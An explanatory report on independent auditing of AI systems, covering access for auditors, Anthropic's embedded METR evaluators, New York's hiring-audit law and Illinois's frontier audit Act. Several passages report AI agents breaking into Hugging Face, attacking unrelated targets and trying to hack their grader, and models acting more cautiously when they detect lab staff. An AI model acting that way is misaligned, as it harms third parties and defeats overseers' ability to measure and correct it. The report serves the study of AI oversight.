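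The EU's AI Act has no counterpart to Article 40, but it gives extensive access to "notified bodies", the officially designated assessors of high-risk AI systems. They can examine training and test data and, on request, the trained model and its parameters. However, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems may assess the systems themselves, without involving a notified body.

### Mediated access and its limits

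Companies often object that audits would expose their trade secrets. Raji and colleagues answer that auditors in other industries routinely see confidential material, and that a company can let an auditor test a product without handing it over. Their example of this mediated access is NIST's face recognition testing. Companies run their models through a custom programming interface, which lets NIST measure performance without seeing the models' inner workings. Even with this access, NIST was slow to look for demographic gaps, as described earlier.

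A similar interface would let an auditor measure how often a current language model gives dangerous or biased answers. Other questions require more access, as the table shows.

| Question about a present-day model | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| How often does it give dangerous or biased answers? | An interface for sending it test questions |
| Did the model refuse a request, or did a separate filter block it? | Records from each part of the system |
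| What did safety training change? | The versions before and after that training, and ideally the weights |
| Did the company follow its own safety procedures? | Internal documents, incident reports and staff interviews |
| How much is AI speeding up the company's research? | Internal research data and staff interviews |

Longpre and colleagues add that outside testers need a version of the model that does not change during the study. Otherwise a second tester may get a different result because the company has updated the product.

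Investigating an incident also depends on internal records. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. Hugging Face might have detected the intrusion by itself, but working out what the agents were trying to do requires records of their actions and reasoning, which an outsider would normally need the developer's help to see.

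Security is a more serious objection than trade secrets, because an auditor with privileged access is another target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models, and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. The risk is a good reason to set security standards for auditors and keep the most sensitive files on the company's own machines, but a weaker reason to refuse access altogether, since the company already trusts many employees with the same material.

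### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like its employees have. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

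Krywko asked two critics about the plan in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued that auditors need access to people more than documents, since even a million files are useless to someone who cannot ask about them. But he also warned that auditors who work in a company's office and socialise with its staff will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The supplier audits described earlier support their concern, since inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. Rotating the evaluators might help, though rotation usually means losing some expertise.

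Both critics also objected to the redactions. Chiodo thought a company that reserved the right to redact in its first proposal had already failed on safety, and Edwards expected political and commercial considerations to determine what was redacted.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out another weakness in the comparison with banks, which is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would partly answer Gyges, as long as companies could not replace evaluators they disliked.

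Anthropic has since put the plan into effect. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by mid-October it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work but says pooled or government funding would be better. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026), quotes the terms of publication, under which Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. The terms also allow METR to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction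 is justified.

These terms are better than the ones METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms, relying solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Two METR publications in November drew on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was able to publish this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic.

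The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that a lot is missing.

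METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers who cannot see it have to trust METR's choice among them. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too young for auditors simply to verify companies' claims, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Anthropic replies that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Both points have merit, and one way to reconcile them would be to let a second group of evaluators, or a regulator, see the unredacted evidence and report whether they agree with METR.

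### Models that respond to the auditor's identity

Even an auditor with full access to a company may not see how its model normally behaves. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported tests that gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

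The effect resembles the hospitals that were cleaner during inspections, but an AI auditor cannot avoid it just by arriving unannounced, because the test questions may reveal the audit. The problem may be worse for embedded evaluators if their tests look like the work of the company's own staff. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of ordinary use would be enough, since they would not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors could run the same test under several identities and compare the answers, as Transluce did. An uninvited researcher who tried this while posing as an ordinary customer might lose the account, unless the company had promised a safe harbour.

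## What is audited, and what happens to the findings

Five of the ten third-party audit schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed audit every company they cover. One audits a random sample, and the other four audit in response to complaints or signs of risk, which suits an agency with too few staff to inspect every company. AI regulators are short of staff too, so the paper proposes a national incident reporting system through which outsiders could report harm from an algorithm.

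### Complaints as a guide

The FDA's database of harmful drug reactions is one model for deciding what to audit. Patients, carers and health professionals send in reports, and the agency's staff look for products with repeated complaints. The FDA may then study a drug further, change its label or reconsider its approval. The Federal Aviation Administration also has a reporting system for flight safety problems. An AI regulator could similarly use reports to set its priorities, then offer outside auditors contracts or bounties to examine the products people report most.

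Complaints can point to real problems. One study found that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. Raji and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Mark and David Geier, which concluded that a US database of suspected vaccine injuries predicts true safety concerns. That study deserves little weight. The Geiers were known for promoting the discredited theory that vaccines cause autism, and a report in the database does not show that a vaccine caused the illness.

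Reports are most useful when the people making them know what happened. Taxpayers are far more likely to comply when banks and employers also report their income, because banks and employers have the exact figures. By contrast, someone turned down for a flat may not know that software scored the application, so the paper also calls for public disclosure of which algorithms are in use.

Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are also less likely to report bad streets or nuisances to a city hotline. Recent complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, show a similar bias, although early ones seemed, if anything, to come more often from minority neighbourhoods. A regulator that relied only on complaints could therefore overlook some of the people an algorithm harms most. The paper suggests adjusting for these differences and asking minority groups for reports,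 but does not explain how to calculate the adjustment. Also auditing a random sample, as the telecommunications scheme does, could catch faults that nobody has reported.

### Questions an audit can answer

Once a regulator has chosen a company, the auditor needs a precise question. The question "Is there bias?" leaves the auditor to decide what counts as bias, against whom, and in which part of the product. Raji and colleagues prefer to ask whether an advertising platform violates the disparate treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a characteristic the law protects, such as race or religion. An auditor given this question knows to look at housing advertisements and could check whether the platform lets landlords exclude people by race, and a regulator can act on the answer.

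The laws and bills of 2022 were vaguer. The Digital Services Act covered "recommender systems" on very large platforms, each too big for a single auditor to examine in full, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act covered "automated decision systems". Neither gave much guidance on how well such systems should perform.

Research on financial audits partly supports precise rules. When Belgium moved towards more rule-based audit standards, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent. But other work suggests that very detailed standards encourage auditors to tick boxes and neglect the skills they need for unusual cases. An audit question taken from a statute also has the same gaps as the statute. For example, a platform could pass a test for disparate treatment even if its algorithm, without using race, showed far fewer housing advertisements to Black users. Raji and colleagues hope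 that admitting many kinds of outsiders will bring in other precise questions.

Repeating audits also matters. Facebook had said it would stop discrimination in job and housing advertisements, but repeated audits revealed that the discrimination was continuing.

### A register of audit reports

Raji and colleagues want every audit to produce a report that goes on a register, where the public, or people who pass a vetting process, could read at least a summary. Companies could then no longer use non-disclosure agreements to hide results, as HireVue did, and regulators would learn of the results directly. Over time, the reports would also show which faults recur, which would help to set standards.

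The evidence that disclosure improves behaviour is mixed. Shares in the drug company SuperGen fell sharply after the FDA revealed that the company had overstated the safety and effectiveness of a cancer drug. A study in Berlin found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when inspection results became public. The paper also reports that publicly recognised auditors are more accurate, especially when they have conflicts of interest, but the study it cites examined stock analysts at brokerage firms.

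Restaurant grades are the main counterexample. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the paper, studied grading in ten US jurisdictions and found inflated and inconsistent grades. Grading also took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. The paper cites other studies that found such schemes ineffective, including a randomised trial of disclosure in King County, Washington, which Ho helped to run. These results suggest that a simple public score can do harm when the inspections behind it are unreliable. They are weaker evidence against publishing a full report, which lets other experts check the work.

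Disclosure also costs money. Raji and colleagues cite a study that put the average cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's reporting rules at $2.2 million per listed company. That study examined section 404, which requires companies to assess their internal financial controls, so much of the money presumably paid for the assessments rather than for publishing the results. An AI audit could cost more or less, but $2.2 million would be under half a percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, and much harder for a start-up to pay.

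"Outsider Oversight" suggests limiting what the public sees as a compromise. It cites the PCAOB, which keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them. But the rule protects auditors, and extending it to AI developers would carry a greater risk. A hiring tool with an undisclosed fault could keep rejecting applicants for a year, and the developer might replace the model before anyone outside learned of the problem. Telling the regulator at once and setting a shorter deadline would reduce that risk.

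### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried compulsory audits with public results but no register. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Each year, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its own website and tell applicants about the tool.

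The main measure is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. Dividing the women's rate of 40% by the men's 50% gives a ratio of 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

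In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked what employers had published four months after the law took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students covered 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

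The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

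The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fell below that mark. Several also said they had clients who paid for a required audit and then declined to publish it. The published reports cannot confirm these accounts, but employers have a motive to withhold bad results. The city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a bad ratio could help someone bring a discrimination suit that would cost the employer much more.

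Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the previous year's audit at the same web address.

Many audits also lacked demographic data on some applicants, which can hide a low ratio. Suppose that in the earlier example another 20 women had applied without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that the tools could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule.

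Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned the quality and independence of the audits, their data and methods, and how companies had posted them. Both accounts come from firms that advise employers on such rules and gain business when enforcement looks likely.

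The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond responding to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up its own process for finding violations. Its confidence is hard to justify, because most test complaints were misdirected and applicants often cannot tell whether the law covers them.

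A central register would make New York's audits easier to find and preserve. It would not stop employers from deciding that the law does not apply to them, and it might give those with bad results another reason to decide that. Wright and colleagues recommend defining covered tools by what they do, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives them. They also see some benefit in the current law, because it makes employers measure their tools and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

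### The Illinois Act

Illinois leaves companies less room to decide whether its audit law covers them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of large frontier developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the thresholds, whichever is later.

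The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. The Act also does not require developers to change auditors, so a developer could hire the same firm every year.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. But the Act requires no accreditation and creates no body to judge competence or discipline bad auditors. None of the third-party schemes in Raji and colleagues' survey combines payment by the auditee with a lack of accreditation, as the Act does. Illinois also has no re-checks like Gujarat's or supervisor like the PCAOB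 to make up for this.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specifically mention testing the models or interviewing staff, so auditors may have to argue that they need to do either.

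The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has met duties built around a safety framework that the developer writes itself. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects its models from theft and manages their internal use. The Act does not specify how strict any of this must be, so a developer could write a lenient framework, follow it and pass. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and check compliance with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could justify comparing the company's public claims with internal evidence.

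The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also include the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

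State officials may ask to see the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, though the Act does not explain how. The Act is more restrictive than the paper's proposed register, which would limit what the public sees but inform regulators directly.

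A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act does not explicitly require a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, but a reported breach of the framework could lead to a fine.

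On the paper's five design features, the Act scores as follows.

| Design feature | What the Act provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Yearly audits of all large frontier developers, mainly against duties built on their own frameworks | Partial |
| Independence | No financial interests or results-based fees, but the developer selects and pays, with no rotation | Weak |
| Privileges | Access to all reasonably necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | Fairly strong |
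| Professional standards | A general competence test, with no accreditation or supervisor | Weak |
| Action after the audit | A published report and possible fines, but redactions by the developer and no explicit duty to adopt recommendations | Partial |

The Act also creates an incident reporting system, but it is much narrower than the one Raji and colleagues proposed. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and members of the public can report one too. The state must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. Most kinds of incident in the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a biased hiring tool would not count. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if the incident materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face might not have met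 that test.

### False assurance

A clean audit report may persuade people that a product is safer or fairer than the auditor has shown. Clearview AI could advertise its accuracy while it faced legal action over its photographs. Under New York's hiring law, an employer can comply by publishing a terrible impact ratio, and the audits do not cover disability or age. Yet Gerchick and colleagues quote news reports which said that the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Some employers and vendors also presented the audits as more complete than they were.

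In Illinois, a company could easily advertise a finding of "substantially complied" as meaning "safe," even if the auditor checked only that the company had followed a lenient framework. Such an audit could be worse than none if it led customers or legislators to stop asking questions.

Brundage et al.'s *Frontier AI Auditing* aims to limit this danger by grading how much confidence an audit can support. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Readers would know from a low level that the auditor had to take more on trust. Illinois requires auditors to state their methods and the information they reviewed, which helps careful readers, but it does not require a grade. New York's audits also stated which groups they measured, and people still overstated what the audits had shown.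 An assurance level would be harder to overlook if companies had to quote it and the audit's scope whenever they advertised the result.
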